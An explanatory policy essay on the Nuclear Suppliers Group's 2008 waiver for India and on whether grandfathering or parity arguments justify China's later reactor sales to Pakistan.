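# China's reactor sales to Pakistan after the US–India nuclear deal, and whether exemptions invite matching exemptions

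## The rules on nuclear supply and the exception made for India

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose member governments agree on common guidelines for nuclear exports, allowed its members to sell reactors and fuel to India. The group's main rule had shut India out of most nuclear trade since 1992 because India has nuclear weapons and keeps part of its nuclear programme closed to international inspectors. The United States had worked for three years to get this exception. Pakistan, India's neighbour and rival, falls under the same rule and received no exception, but China has continued to build power reactors there. Four Chinese-supplied units now run at Chashma, in Punjab province, and a fifth, much larger one is under construction at a cost of about $4.8 billion, most of it on Chinese credit, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Chashma 5 safeguards approved*.

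### Five nuclear-weapon states and everyone else

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. Every other state counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has exploded a device since. The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. The remaining members promise not to make or receive nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In exchange, the treaty affirms their right to civil nuclear technology and commits every member, including the five, to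 negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, seven years after the treaty's cutoff for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan tested in May 1998, a few weeks after India had tested again. Either could join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons and opening its whole nuclear programme to inspectors, and neither has signed. Changing the cutoff date is hardly realistic, because an amendment needs the support of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's board. Few states are outside the treaty. *Legally bound*, Liou's explainer for the IAEA, counts 191 parties and names only India, Israel and Pakistan as non-members with safeguards agreements of an older and narrower type.

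Article III.2 of the treaty also bars parties from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. The clause covers sales to India and Pakistan, which are non-nuclear-weapon states by the treaty's definition. But exporters generally took it to require inspection only of what they sold and of the material it produced. On that reading, a supplier could lawfully build an inspected power reactor in a country that was making plutonium for bombs at another site.

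### A suppliers' group without legal force

India's 1974 nuclear test gave exporters a reason to go further than the treaty. India had made the plutonium in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water, a special form of water that some reactors need, from the United States. It had promised both countries that it would use their supplies only for peaceful purposes. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) shows Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, admitting to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. Kissinger then chose a small, quiet meeting of the main exporters over a large public conference. Seven governments met in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

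France was reluctant to join the suppliers' group. It had not signed the NPT at that time, and its diplomats feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves. American officials thought that West Germany and Japan would probably stay away without France. Kissinger persuaded France to join by assuring it that the group would decide everything by consensus. This weakened the first guidelines, which did not require safeguards on a buyer's whole nuclear programme because France opposed them.

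The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, still decides by consensus, and its guidelines are still not legally binding. According to the group's current description of itself, published by the IAEA as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), each member commits to applying the guidelines through its national law and makes its own decision on each export licence. The group does not vote on individual sales. It has no formal secretariat and no general budget. If members believe that another member's sale breaches the guidelines, they can object and ask for an explanation, but they have no tribunal to take the matter to.

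The members published their guidelines in 1978 and then stopped meeting for more than a decade, partly because they could not agree on how much of a buyer's programme inspectors should see. The group revived after the discovery, around the time of the Gulf War, of how far Iraq had got with a secret weapons programme. Meeting in Warsaw in 1992, the members agreed to make significant new nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state had accepted IAEA safeguards on all its current and future nuclear activities. The rule applies to items on the group's "trigger list", which includes reactors, fuel, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT already had to accept those safeguards, so the rule shut out the states that had stayed outside the treaty. It did not cover agreements and contracts from 3 April 1992 or earlier, according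 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. That exception would matter a great deal for Pakistan.

### Two kinds of safeguards, at one site

Full-scope safeguards are inspections of a state's entire peaceful nuclear programme. For a state without recognised weapons, this means everything nuclear it has, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows it only a peaceful programme. The older alternative is facility-specific safeguards (the IAEA's term is "item-specific"), under which inspectors see only the plants and material that a particular agreement lists.

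Pakistan's first Chinese power reactor, Chashma-1, illustrates the difference. Its safeguards rest on the IAEA's *Agreement of 24 February 1993* (1993), which Pakistan signed with the agency in Vienna. The agreement covers a 300-megawatt reactor from China, but of the station's equipment it includes only the reactor itself, the pressure vessel, the machine that loads and unloads fuel, and the control rods. It also covers the fuel that China sends and any nuclear material that the reactor produces, including material later derived from it. Pakistan promises to use none of this for weapons or any other military purpose. The IAEA keeps an inventory, and Pakistan must report new arrivals within thirty days. Before moving spent fuel from Chashma-1 to a plant that is not on the inventory, Pakistan must tell the agency and wait until arrangements for inspection there are in place. The second plant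 stays on the inventory only while it holds the inspected material.

Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini (2015), in *Pakistan's Chashma Plutonium Separation Plant*, used satellite images to identify a tall, windowless building next to the power station as the likely site of a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. They thought it might already be running. A decade later, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, still found its status unclear. If the identification is right, the plant is meant to process fuel from four reactors at Khushab, which Pakistan built to make plutonium for its weapons. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Pakistan has roughly 170 warheads, but they warn that their evidence on Pakistan is thinner than on most other nuclear-armed states.

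None of this breaches the Chashma-1 agreement, which lets inspectors check that plutonium from the Chinese reactor is not diverted but does not let them inspect the building next door or Khushab. Full-scope safeguards would open all three sites to inspection, so Pakistan could not accept them and keep making weapons material. The 1992 rule in effect made India and Pakistan choose between imported reactors and nuclear weapons, and both kept their weapons.

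### From a joint statement to a meeting in Vienna

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that they wanted to end the restrictions on nuclear supply to India. Bush undertook to seek changes in American law and to persuade other governments to adjust the international rules. In return, according to the preamble to India's 2008 safeguards agreement with the IAEA, India would separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones in phases, declare the civil plants to the agency, and voluntarily place them under safeguards. The military plants would stay closed to inspectors.

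The US–India deal took three years to carry out, in steps described in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a 2012 Congressional Research Service report for American legislators. In December 2006 Bush signed the Hyde Act, which let him waive several requirements of US nuclear export law for India. The two governments settled the text of a cooperation agreement in July 2007. On 1 August 2008 the IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement for India's civil plants. Pakistan, then on the board, went along with the decision despite its reservations about special treatment for India, according to NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Overview*.

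The deal still needed the approval of the NSG, where any single government could block it. A first meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement. The members met again in Vienna on 4 September for a planned two-day session that ran to a third day. *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, published by the Arms Control Association, gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the demand for two additions to the American draft: trade should end if India tested another weapon, and members should not sell India the technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, either of which can yield material for bombs. India wanted an exemption without such conditions. Condoleezza Rice, the US Secretary of State, lobbied by telephone. On 5 September India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued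 a statement that repeated existing Indian policy, including a voluntary halt to nuclear tests. After that statement and slight changes to the text, the last objectors (apparently Austria, Ireland and New Zealand) gave way.

The members adopted the decision on 6 September. One diplomat told Reuters that "complete silence" followed and that many governments felt the Americans had pressed them into it. Consensus in the NSG requires only that nobody objects at the end, so members can let a decision pass without being persuaded. The US Congress then approved the bilateral agreement by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate, and it came into force on 6 December.

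### What the waiver contains

The decision is a waiver in the strict sense, an exemption that the group responsible for a rule grants openly. Its official text, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), is short. In paragraph 2 the members take note of seven steps by India, which they describe as voluntary:

- a decision to separate civil plants from the rest in phases and to declare them to the IAEA
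- the safeguards agreement for those civil plants
- a commitment to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, again for civil plants only
- restraint in passing enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lack it
- a national system of export controls
- alignment of India's control lists with the NSG's, and a commitment to follow the group's guidelines
- a continued halt to nuclear testing, and readiness to work towards a treaty against producing material for weapons

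How much India gave up is debatable. The testing halt was already Indian policy, and the treaty in the last item did not yet exist. The Arms Control Association called the Additional Protocol "largely symbolic" in India's case because the country's weapons sector would remain uninspected. Opening more civil plants to inspection was a real concession, although India decided which plants counted as civil. None of the listed commitments requires India to stop making material for weapons.

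Paragraph 3 grants the permission by setting aside paragraphs 4(a), 4(b) and 4(c) of the NSG's guidelines for nuclear items. Paragraph 4(a) is the full-scope rule of 1992, 4(b) is a narrow exception to it for supplies that an existing inspected plant needs in order to run safely, and 4(c) exempts older agreements. Members may therefore send India reactors, fuel and other trigger-list items without requiring full-scope safeguards, so long as the purpose is peaceful and the items go to civil plants under IAEA safeguards. A parallel clause does the same for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. All the other guidelines still apply, including those that call for restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology.

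They also agreed to tell one another at each annual meeting which transfers to India they had approved. The waiver has no end date, and it does not provide for trade to stop if India conducts a nuclear test. New Zealand declared that in such a case it would expect the exemption to become "null and void", and Japan and Ireland issued similar statements, but these are national positions. The text provides instead for a meeting if any member thinks circumstances call for one. That meeting would decide by consensus, as the group did when it granted the waiver, so one government friendly to India could keep the trade open.

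The United States persuaded the other members to accept the exception, but it allows every member to sell to India. Its operative words are "Participating Governments may transfer", and the Congressional Research Service concluded that decisions about nuclear commerce with India now lay almost entirely with individual governments. France signed a cooperation agreement with India on 30 September 2008, ten days before the United States signed its own. Russia followed on 5 December. That same month, the French company AREVA agreed to sell India 300 tonnes of uranium, which it later delivered. American companies had not begun nuclear trade with India by mid-2012, largely because an Indian law of 2010 exposed reactor suppliers to claims after an accident. Permission to sell has not guaranteed sales for others either. In November 2026, Nippon.com still carried the headline *Little Progress Seen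 in Japan's Nuclear Plant Exports to India* (2026).

### China, Pakistan and the question of matching

China, one of the governments now free to sell to India, was also Pakistan's established nuclear supplier. It first promised Pakistan a power reactor in 1989, according to *Page 292 from FCO 177-540* (2023), an archive's summary of a British Foreign Office paper, which attributes the subsequent delay to technical difficulties and international pressure. The reactor, Chashma-1, began commercial operation in 2000. China did not belong to the NSG when it made the sale, so the 1992 rule did not bind it. It joined in 2004, and new members accept the group's guidelines in full. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) lists China among the 45 governments that adopted the Indian waiver by consensus that year, so China could have blocked it. In 2009 China's state nuclear company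 agreed to supply Pakistan with two more reactors, Chashma-3 and Chashma-4.

Defenders of the later sales have argued both that they fall under an agreement older than China's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and that Pakistan deserves what India received. These arguments fit together poorly, since a sale that the old agreement already permits needs no precedent from India. The timing suggests that the exemption for India prompted the sales, but China had been selling reactors to Pakistan long before anyone proposed a waiver and might have sold these two anyway. The broader question is whether a great power that wins its partner an exemption from a rule it shares with a rival makes the rival more likely to take a matching exemption for a partner of its own. The answer matters for other technologies that powerful states ration among their partners, which now include advanced AI chips.

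## Grandfathering: which Pakistani reactors the old agreements cover

China's claim that an older agreement covers its reactor sales to Pakistan depends on paragraph 4(c) of the NSG's guidelines. The paragraph allows grandfathering, which means not applying a rule to a transaction if the agreement behind it predates the rule or the supplier's acceptance of it. The United States objects to the later sales but accepts that Chashma-1 and Chashma-2 qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026). The dispute is about the five reactors China has sold to Pakistan since, and much of it concerns the meaning of "agreements", which the guidelines do not define.

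### The wording of paragraph 4(c)

The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011) reproduces the guidelines as they stood in July 2011. Under paragraph 4(c), neither the full-scope rule in 4(a) nor the safety exception in 4(b) applies to older deals. For governments that belonged to the group when it adopted the rule, this exemption covers "agreements or contracts drawn up on or prior to April 3, 1992". For governments that accepted the guidelines later, the rule applies only to "agreements (to be) drawn up after their date of adherence".

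China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group late, so its cut-off falls in 2004, and the sentence that governs its case does not mention contracts. A supplier that wants to keep selling can argue that this omission matters. The phrase "agreements or contracts" elsewhere in the rule suggests that the drafters distinguished governments' agreements to cooperate from the contracts that companies then sign for particular goods. If so, the rule restricts a latecomer's new agreements but not new contracts under an old one. China could then sign a reactor contract with Pakistan in any year, provided that the two governments had agreed to cooperate before 2004.

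Taken literally, though, this argument would also let a latecomer sell a reactor under a new contract even if it had no older agreement, because a contract would never count as an agreement. The group can hardly have meant that. "Agreements" here probably includes contracts. In that case, a 2010 contract is an agreement drawn up after China's date of adherence, and the rule applies to it. The omission therefore helps China less than it first appears to, but the wording does not rule out China's interpretation.

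The members missed a chance to remove the doubt. According to IDSA's *China's Reactor Sale to Pakistan*, a brief from an Indian defence research institute, a working group set up in 1993 agreed on a strict meaning for the "exceptional cases" in paragraph 4(b) but left "agreements or contracts" undefined. Under that meaning, a transfer counted as exceptional only if it prevented or corrected a serious radiological hazard that no other means could realistically deal with.

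Paragraph 4(d) attaches two conditions to transfers allowed by 4(c). The goods must be under IAEA safeguards that meet the agency's standard for how long inspections last and what they cover, and suppliers undertake to "strive for the earliest possible implementation" of full-scope safeguards under the old agreement. The undertaking is vague, and a supplier could comply for decades without achieving full-scope safeguards. But it suggests that the members regarded old agreements as exceptions to bring under the rule as soon as they could. Starting new reactors under such an agreement twenty or thirty years later is hard to reconcile with that view. China can reply that 4(d) regulates transfers under old agreements, so the members must have expected such transfers to continue after the rule took effect.

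### A narrow reading and a broad one

On a narrow reading, paragraph 4(c) covers only specific contracts that the supplier signed before its date of adherence, so that a new member doesn't have to break a promise to a customer. John Wolf, the US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, took this view at a congressional hearing ten days before the group admitted China. He described the exception as an allowance for "the completion of agreements and contracts" from before membership, which implies that the exempted cooperation would end (House Committee on International Relations, *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, 2004). China had already accepted a similar arrangement when it agreed with the United States to stop nuclear cooperation with Iran. The two governments exempted two existing projects, and by 2004 both were slowly winding down.

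On a broad reading, the paragraph covers anything that falls within an older framework agreement, meaning a general agreement between governments to cooperate, no matter when the companies sign the contract. This reading has some logic too, because a state may have made expensive plans based on a framework agreement, and its partner may owe it more than the goods already on order. But framework agreements tend to be vague and long-lived, and one without an end date would exempt the two countries' nuclear trade permanently.

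The table applies both readings to the seven power reactors that China has built or is building in Pakistan. Sizes are gross, meaning that the electricity the station itself uses has not been subtracted. The costs come from different years and are only a rough guide.

| Reactor | Contract | Construction began | Size (MW) | Cost | Status | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
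| Chashma-1 | 1991 | August 1993 | 325 | $900 million | Operating since 2000 | Covered | Covered |
| Chashma-2 | May 2004 | December 2005 | 325 | $860 million | Operating since 2011 | Covered | Covered |
| Chashma-3 | 2009–10 | 2011 | 340 | $2.37 billion with Chashma-4 | Operating since 2016 | Not covered | Covered |
| Chashma-4 | 2009–10 | December 2011 | 340 | See Chashma-3 | Operating since 2017 | Not covered | Covered |
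| Karachi-2 | 2013 | August 2015 | 1,100 | $9.6 billion with Karachi-3 | Operating since 2021 | Not covered | Covered |
| Karachi-3 | 2013 | May 2016 | 1,100 | See Karachi-2 | Operating since 2022 | Not covered | Covered |
| Chashma-5 | 2023, after a cooperation agreement in 2017 | December 2024 | 1,200 | $4.8 billion | Under construction, power due September 2030 | Not covered | Covered |

All seven are pressurised water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, though some accounts wrongly call Chashma-3 and 4 heavy-water reactors. The narrow reading covers 650 of the 4,730 megawatts of capacity that China has sold to Pakistan, or about 14 percent. The six working reactors now produce about 17 percent of Pakistan's electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026), so the legal question affects the country's power supply.

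China has kept to the safeguards condition in paragraph 4(d), at least in form, because Pakistan has also made facility-specific agreements with the IAEA for the later reactors. The agreement for Chashma-3 and 4, listed in the United Nations' *No. 49259. International Atomic Energy Agency and Pakistan* (2017), dates from 15 April 2011, about when work began. The agreements for the larger reactors came later in construction. The IAEA's *Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Government* (2017) records that the agency's board approved the one for Karachi-2 and 3 on 8 March 2017, and it took effect on 3 May, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Karachi-2 had by then been under construction for about twenty months. The board approved the agreement for Chashma-5 only in March 2026, more than a year after the first concrete was poured. These dates do not show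 a breach, because paragraph 4(d) applies to the transfer of listed equipment, not to the pouring of concrete.

The IAEA board's unanimous vote to approve a safeguards agreement for Chashma Unit 5 has no bearing on paragraph 4(c), because the board was deciding whether the agency should inspect the reactor, and it is up to the NSG whether China may sell it. *IAEA Board of Governors Approves Safeguards Agreement for Chashma Unit 5*, from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents the vote as a sign of international confidence in Pakistan.

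### The agreement of 1986

The oldest document China could rely on is its agreement with Pakistan on cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, signed on 15 September 1986 and in force since 10 November that year. It has no end date. IDSA quotes the key clauses. Article II says cooperation "may include" the design, construction and operation of research and power reactors, among other fields. Article III adds that the two sides may cooperate by supplying "relevant material and equipment".

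Those clauses are broad enough to cover all seven reactors and any number of others, but they only permit cooperation. The passages IDSA quotes do not oblige China to supply a reactor, or specify a number, size or deadline. If paragraph 4(c) is meant to keep new members from having to breach existing commitments, the 1986 agreement gives China little to protect, since China could have refused to build Karachi-2 without breaching it.

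Under the broad reading, an agreement of indefinite duration would also exempt Chinese reactors in Pakistan from the full-scope rule permanently. This is awkward because Pakistan was the customer for whose sake China had stayed out of the NSG. China would have joined the group without accepting its main rule where that rule mattered most. IDSA thinks China more or less intended this, and the history of China's entry gives that view some support.

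### How China joined

In the mid-1990s the United States asked China to join either the NSG or the Zangger Committee, an older group of exporters that interprets the supply clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and does not require full-scope safeguards. NSG officials also invited China to join their group, but after talks in 1996 the NSG's chairman reported that China was "adamant" in refusing the full-scope rule. China chose the Zangger Committee in 1997. Wolf told the House Committee on International Relations that the reason was obvious, since China was supplying Chashma-1.

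China then softened its position and asked more specific questions. In 2001 a Chinese ambassador, Sha, told NSG representatives that the rule could affect "existing and potential future cooperation" with Pakistan. IDSA recounts that a year later China asked how the group handled existing contracts and how members might apply the clause to nuclear trade with India, where Russia was relying on an old agreement of its own. The group's representatives explained the clause but admitted to "differing views on whether it might apply in particular instances". Chinese officials asked about the clause again in Vienna in the autumn of 2003.

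IDSA concludes that China applied only once it was satisfied that its trade with Pakistan was safe. That may be right, and the group had certainly told China, as a warning or a reassurance, that the clause was open to argument. But Sha's remark is also evidence against IDSA's conclusion, because China would have had no reason to worry about "potential future cooperation" if it had believed that the 1986 agreement already covered every later sale.

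China applied to join the NSG on 26 January 2004 and sent a diplomatic note to the IAEA the same day, which the agency published in *Communication du 26 janvier 2004 adressée à l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique* (2004). The note lists the non-proliferation measures China had taken and states that China will follow the NSG's guidelines once admitted. It does not mention Pakistan, older contracts or any reservation about the full-scope rule. In a separate communication to the group, China said it would make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply in its own export law.

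Under a procedure the NSG adopted in 2001, a government first notified the IAEA that it would act in accordance with the guidelines and only then applied for membership. China promised to follow them only "once admitted". Chinese and Pakistani companies signed the Chashma-2 contract in early May 2004, between China's application and its admission. The group accepted China at its annual meeting in Gothenburg, Sweden, on 28 May, according to Xinhua's *China joins Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2004), though IDSA dates the membership from 10 June. Had China adhered in January in the usual way, the contract would have been signed more than three months too late to count as an existing contract, which even the narrow reading allows.

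American legislators noticed the timing. At the hearing on 18 May, Representative Tom Lantos accepted that the exception would cover Chashma-2 but warned against "the Chinese fine print". He feared China would later justify more sales as "follow on contracts" and wanted a written and exclusive account of what the existing contract included. Gary Ackerman, another member of the committee, asked Wolf whether he had seen the contract. Wolf had not, and was not aware that anyone in the government had asked for it. The United States had requested "prompt information" on everything China wished to exempt, but Wolf did not know of any reply.

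### What China told the group in 2004

When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it told the members in confidence about its commitments to Pakistan. The German government confirmed to its parliament seven years later that China had made a statement about existing supply contracts on admission and that the members had agreed to keep it secret (Deutscher Bundestag, *Maßnahmen zur Stärkung der Non-Proliferation und nuklearen Exportkontrolle*, 2011). The statement's contents are known only from second-hand accounts.

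The most detailed version comes from Condoleezza Rice, in a written answer to the US Senate. Hibbs (2011), in *Condoleezza Rice and Germany on the Sino-Pakistan Deal*, quotes it at length. By Rice's account, China disclosed that it would continue to provide:

- lifetime support and fuel for Chashma-1 and Chashma-2
- heavy water and safety services for the old Canadian-built power reactor at Karachi, which has since closed
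- fuel and safety services for two research reactors

The list includes no further power reactors. Rice added that China would need the NSG's "accommodation" to supply any, and that the United States did not expect the members to agree.

Mark Hibbs, a nuclear trade specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, also spoke to people who were present when China joined. They recalled that China had not only given a list but also stated that it had no intention of selling Pakistan any power reactors after Chashma-2 (Hibbs 2011, *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*). According to his earlier account for Carnegie, *Pakistan Deal Signals China's Growing Nuclear Assertiveness* (2010), the old framework agreement committed China to Chashma-2, fuel in perpetuity and "more research reactors", whereas Rice mentioned only support for existing research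 reactors. None of these accounts includes a third power reactor.

IDSA finds it "very unlikely" that China would have agreed to end future cooperation with Pakistan. The NSG had courted China for a decade, and China had raised the problem of Pakistan repeatedly and got its way even on the order of the paperwork. IDSA therefore doubts that China would have given up the point it cared about most. This is a reasonable inference from China's bargaining position, but IDSA offers no evidence about the meeting itself. Hibbs, by contrast, has unnamed witnesses and a written answer from a secretary of state whose government favoured the narrow reading.

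The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a government can say it has no plans to sell more reactors without promising that its plans won't change. China may well have listed its commitments and said it planned nothing else, without ruling out future sales. IDSA would then be right that China made no binding promise, and Hibbs's sources would be right about what they heard.

But the list weakens China's later case even if China promised nothing. The other members had asked what the grandfathering clause would cover, and if China already had an agreement to build Chashma-3 and 4, it should have said so then.

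The date of Rice's answer is uncertain. Hibbs gives April 2005, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Questions for the Record Submitted to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice* (2006), a set of her written answers on the India deal, is dated 5 April 2006. If the passage on China comes from that set, Pakistani officials had announced plans for more reactors a year before Rice wrote that she knew of none. Her answer would then be weak evidence of what China was planning by 2006, though it may still be good evidence of what China had disclosed in 2004.

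### The agreement that China cited in 2010

Chinese officials initially justified the export of Chashma-3 and 4 by pointing to political developments in South Asia, including the NSG's exemption for India, rather than by calling it an old commitment. They gave Hibbs this explanation in March 2010, the same month he saw the two reactors on a display panel at a nuclear industry exhibition in Beijing. The panel listed them among the projects of a subsidiary of China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the state company that builds China's reactors in Pakistan. In April, Hibbs reported for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that diplomats from other NSG countries expected China to keep to political arguments and not to cite any confidential agreement with Pakistan.

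China's public line changed over the next few months. Chinese companies signed a construction contract in June, according to Reuters' *China firms join Pakistan nuclear push* (2010). At the NSG's annual meeting in New Zealand that month, several governments asked China for an explanation. Its delegates replied only that all current and future exports would follow the guidelines, which many attendees took as a hint that the reactors fell under an old agreement. C3S's *Can China Sell One GW Nuclear Power Reactor to Pakistan* (2010) reports that a CNNC vice-president, Qiu Jiangang, told a conference in Beijing on 20 September that the contracts were signed. The next day, Buckley's *China confirms two nuclear reactors for Pakistan* (2010) reported the foreign ministry's firmest confirmation so far, along with comments suggesting that China saw no need for the NSG's approval.

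On 21 September 2010, the Chinese government stated that the sale was based on a bilateral agreement of 2003, according to the German government's summary in the Deutscher Bundestag paper. Germany accepted this and classed the two reactors as an "Altfall" (old case), to which the full-scope rule did not apply. The summary does not include the agreement's title, exact date or terms.

An agreement from 2003 would be better evidence for China than the one from 1986, depending on its contents. If it named Chashma-3 and 4 and obliged China to build them, China could defend the sale without the broad reading, because it would have made a specific commitment before its date of adherence and signed only the commercial contracts later. A strict reader might object that a commitment between governments is not yet a contract, but paragraph 4(c) says "agreements", and a promise to build two particular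 reactors is surely one. If the 2003 agreement was another general framework, it adds nothing to the older one.

Later events make it hard to believe that China had made a specific commitment. On 10 April 2005, ten months after China joined the NSG, Pakistani officials announced an agreement under which China would supply two more 300-megawatt reactors within ten years. IDSA, citing the *Financial Times*, thinks the two sides reached it when the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, visited Pakistan early that month. Hibbs reported that Pakistan pressed China to approve the project in 2006 and that China was reluctant, which would be odd if China had already committed itself three years earlier.

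Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission does not seem to have regarded the reactors as a sale carried over from an old agreement either. Its planning document for Chashma-3 and 4, quoted by IDSA, predicted that the project would help to "unshackle" Pakistan from the NSG's embargo and prompt other suppliers to follow. Other suppliers had no old bilateral agreement to rely on, so the prediction makes sense only if people saw the sale as a break with the rule.

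None of this disproves the Chinese claim. Governments often announce the same deal twice, and the April 2005 agreement may have carried out an earlier one, a possibility IDSA mentions in a footnote. Foreign diplomats had predicted that China would avoid citing old agreements, but they were wrong. A government can also make a political argument while holding a legal one in reserve. But China could strengthen its case considerably by showing other governments the 2003 text. Hibbs reports that in June 2011, nine months after the statement, the NSG's members were still far from agreeing on whether the clause covered the sale.

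### How well each reactor fits

China finished Chashma-1 four years before joining the NSG in 2004, so the reactor itself hardly needs paragraph 4(c). The clause matters only for the fuel and services China has supplied since then. Both are on Rice's list, and a supplier that builds a reactor can fairly regard fuelling it as part of the original agreement.

Chashma-2 also qualifies on both readings, by about three weeks. Some legislators disliked that China signed the contract while its application to the group was pending, but the contract met the clause's deadline. China had also said before its admission that it would give the group the details of the sale. Wolf told the committee that the United States had known of the plan "for some time" and would have preferred no such cooperation, but he did not consider it a violation.

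For Chashma-3 and 4, the narrow reading is stronger. The contracts date from 2009 and 2010, five years or more after China's adherence, and no account of what China disclosed in 2004 mentions the reactors. Still, these two have the strongest case for grandfathering of the five later reactors. They are close copies of the first two, on the same site, and China has named an agreement that it says provided for them. If that agreement were made public and showed that China had committed to two more units at Chashma, the broader reading would be stronger.

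The Karachi reactors have no comparable support. China and Pakistan reached the deal in mid-2013. According to Hibbs (2013), in *China Provides Nuclear Reactors to Pakistan*, China again claimed that a bilateral agreement from before 2004 covered the sale, though most NSG members disagreed. The reactors are more than three times the size of those at Chashma and were the first exports of a new Chinese design. Pakistan's 2005 energy plan foresaw reactors of about 1,000 megawatts, but China did not offer its own design of that size until 2006, after telling Pakistan that intellectual property rights prevented it from exporting a 600-megawatt model. China could therefore hardly have been bound before mid-2004 to supply these particular reactors. The 1986 agreement covers them only under the fullest form of the broad reading, which treats it as standing permission for whatever the two countries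 decide to build.

Chashma-5 has the weakest claim to grandfathering because Pakistan signed the deal for it in June 2023, nineteen years after China joined the NSG. Pakistan's regulator issued the construction licence on 26 December 2024, and workers poured the first concrete four days later. On 10 November 2026 the prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, attended a ceremony for the fitting of the reactor's inner dome and said the work was ahead of schedule.

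Even the most literal argument from the wording fails for Chashma-5, because it depends on the reactor contract not being an "agreement". China and Pakistan signed a cooperation agreement specifically for Chashma-5 in 2017, as Nuclear Engineering International notes, and that agreement was plainly "drawn up after" China's date of adherence. China would have to describe it as a detail of the 1986 agreement, and by that reasoning no nuclear agreement it ever makes with Pakistan could count as new.

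## Parity: should Pakistan get what India got?

If no old agreement covers the later reactors, China and Pakistan can still argue that Pakistan should receive the same treatment as India. Pakistan has made this parity claim since 2005, mostly to the United States. Soon after the US–India announcement, it urged Washington to leave the arrangement open to other countries, according to the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, but the Bush administration made clear that India was a one-time exception. In February 2010, Pakistan's ambassador in Washington, Husain Haqqani, said his country wanted an agreement with the United States "like the one it had with India", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Double Standards & Pakistan’s Quest for Nuclear Power* (2010).

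Supporters of parity give three reasons: that India and Pakistan have the same standing outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that India's deal upset the military balance in South Asia, and that Pakistan needs electricity as badly as India does. An objection that refutes one of these reasons may not affect the others.

### Equal treatment outside the treaty

The argument from equal treatment has three premises and a conclusion:

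1. India and Pakistan are in the same position. Both have nuclear weapons, neither has signed the treaty, and both keep military plants closed to inspectors.
2. The NSG has set its full-scope rule aside for India.
3. If the group sets a rule aside for one country, it should do the same for any other country in that position.
4. So the group should set the rule aside for Pakistan.

Pakistan still argues this way. In October 2026 it complained that discriminatory exemptions and selective safeguards were undermining non-proliferation, especially in South Asia, according to Sputnik Arabic's *باكستان تحذر من تقويض نظام عدم الانتشار النووي وتتهم الهند بتعزيز ترسانتها* (2026). India has long made a similar complaint, rejecting the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself as discriminatory. The Indian Ministry of External Affairs' *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India on the Civil Nuclear Initiative*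 (2008), which helped win over the last objectors in Vienna, also called for "universal, non-discriminatory" nuclear disarmament.

Critics mostly say the two countries are in different positions. A. Q. Khan, a leading scientist in Pakistan's weapons programme, built a secret network to buy equipment for it and later used similar channels to sell enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. *India’s Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* (Parekh, 2026) gives the usual Indian view that India's record is "impeccable" and Pakistan's is not. Pakistan calls the Khan affair a "closed chapter", but Sharad Joshi, an analyst at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, replies that foreign governments still have questions about the network's members and reach.

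India's record is not quite impeccable, since it misused imports to make the plutonium for its 1974 test. But for a suppliers' group, the Khan network's sale of enrichment technology to three other governments is worse. Pakistan's better reply is that the network has little bearing on power reactors. Khan sold designs and parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and an inspected Chinese reactor gives Pakistan nothing of that kind to resell.

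George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment told a congressional hearing, published as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Civil Nuclear Cooperation with Pakistan* (2015), that the network had done enormous damage but that Pakistan had since cooperated fairly well with the United States on securing its arsenal. He asked what reason Pakistan would have to change course if it expected to be isolated forever.

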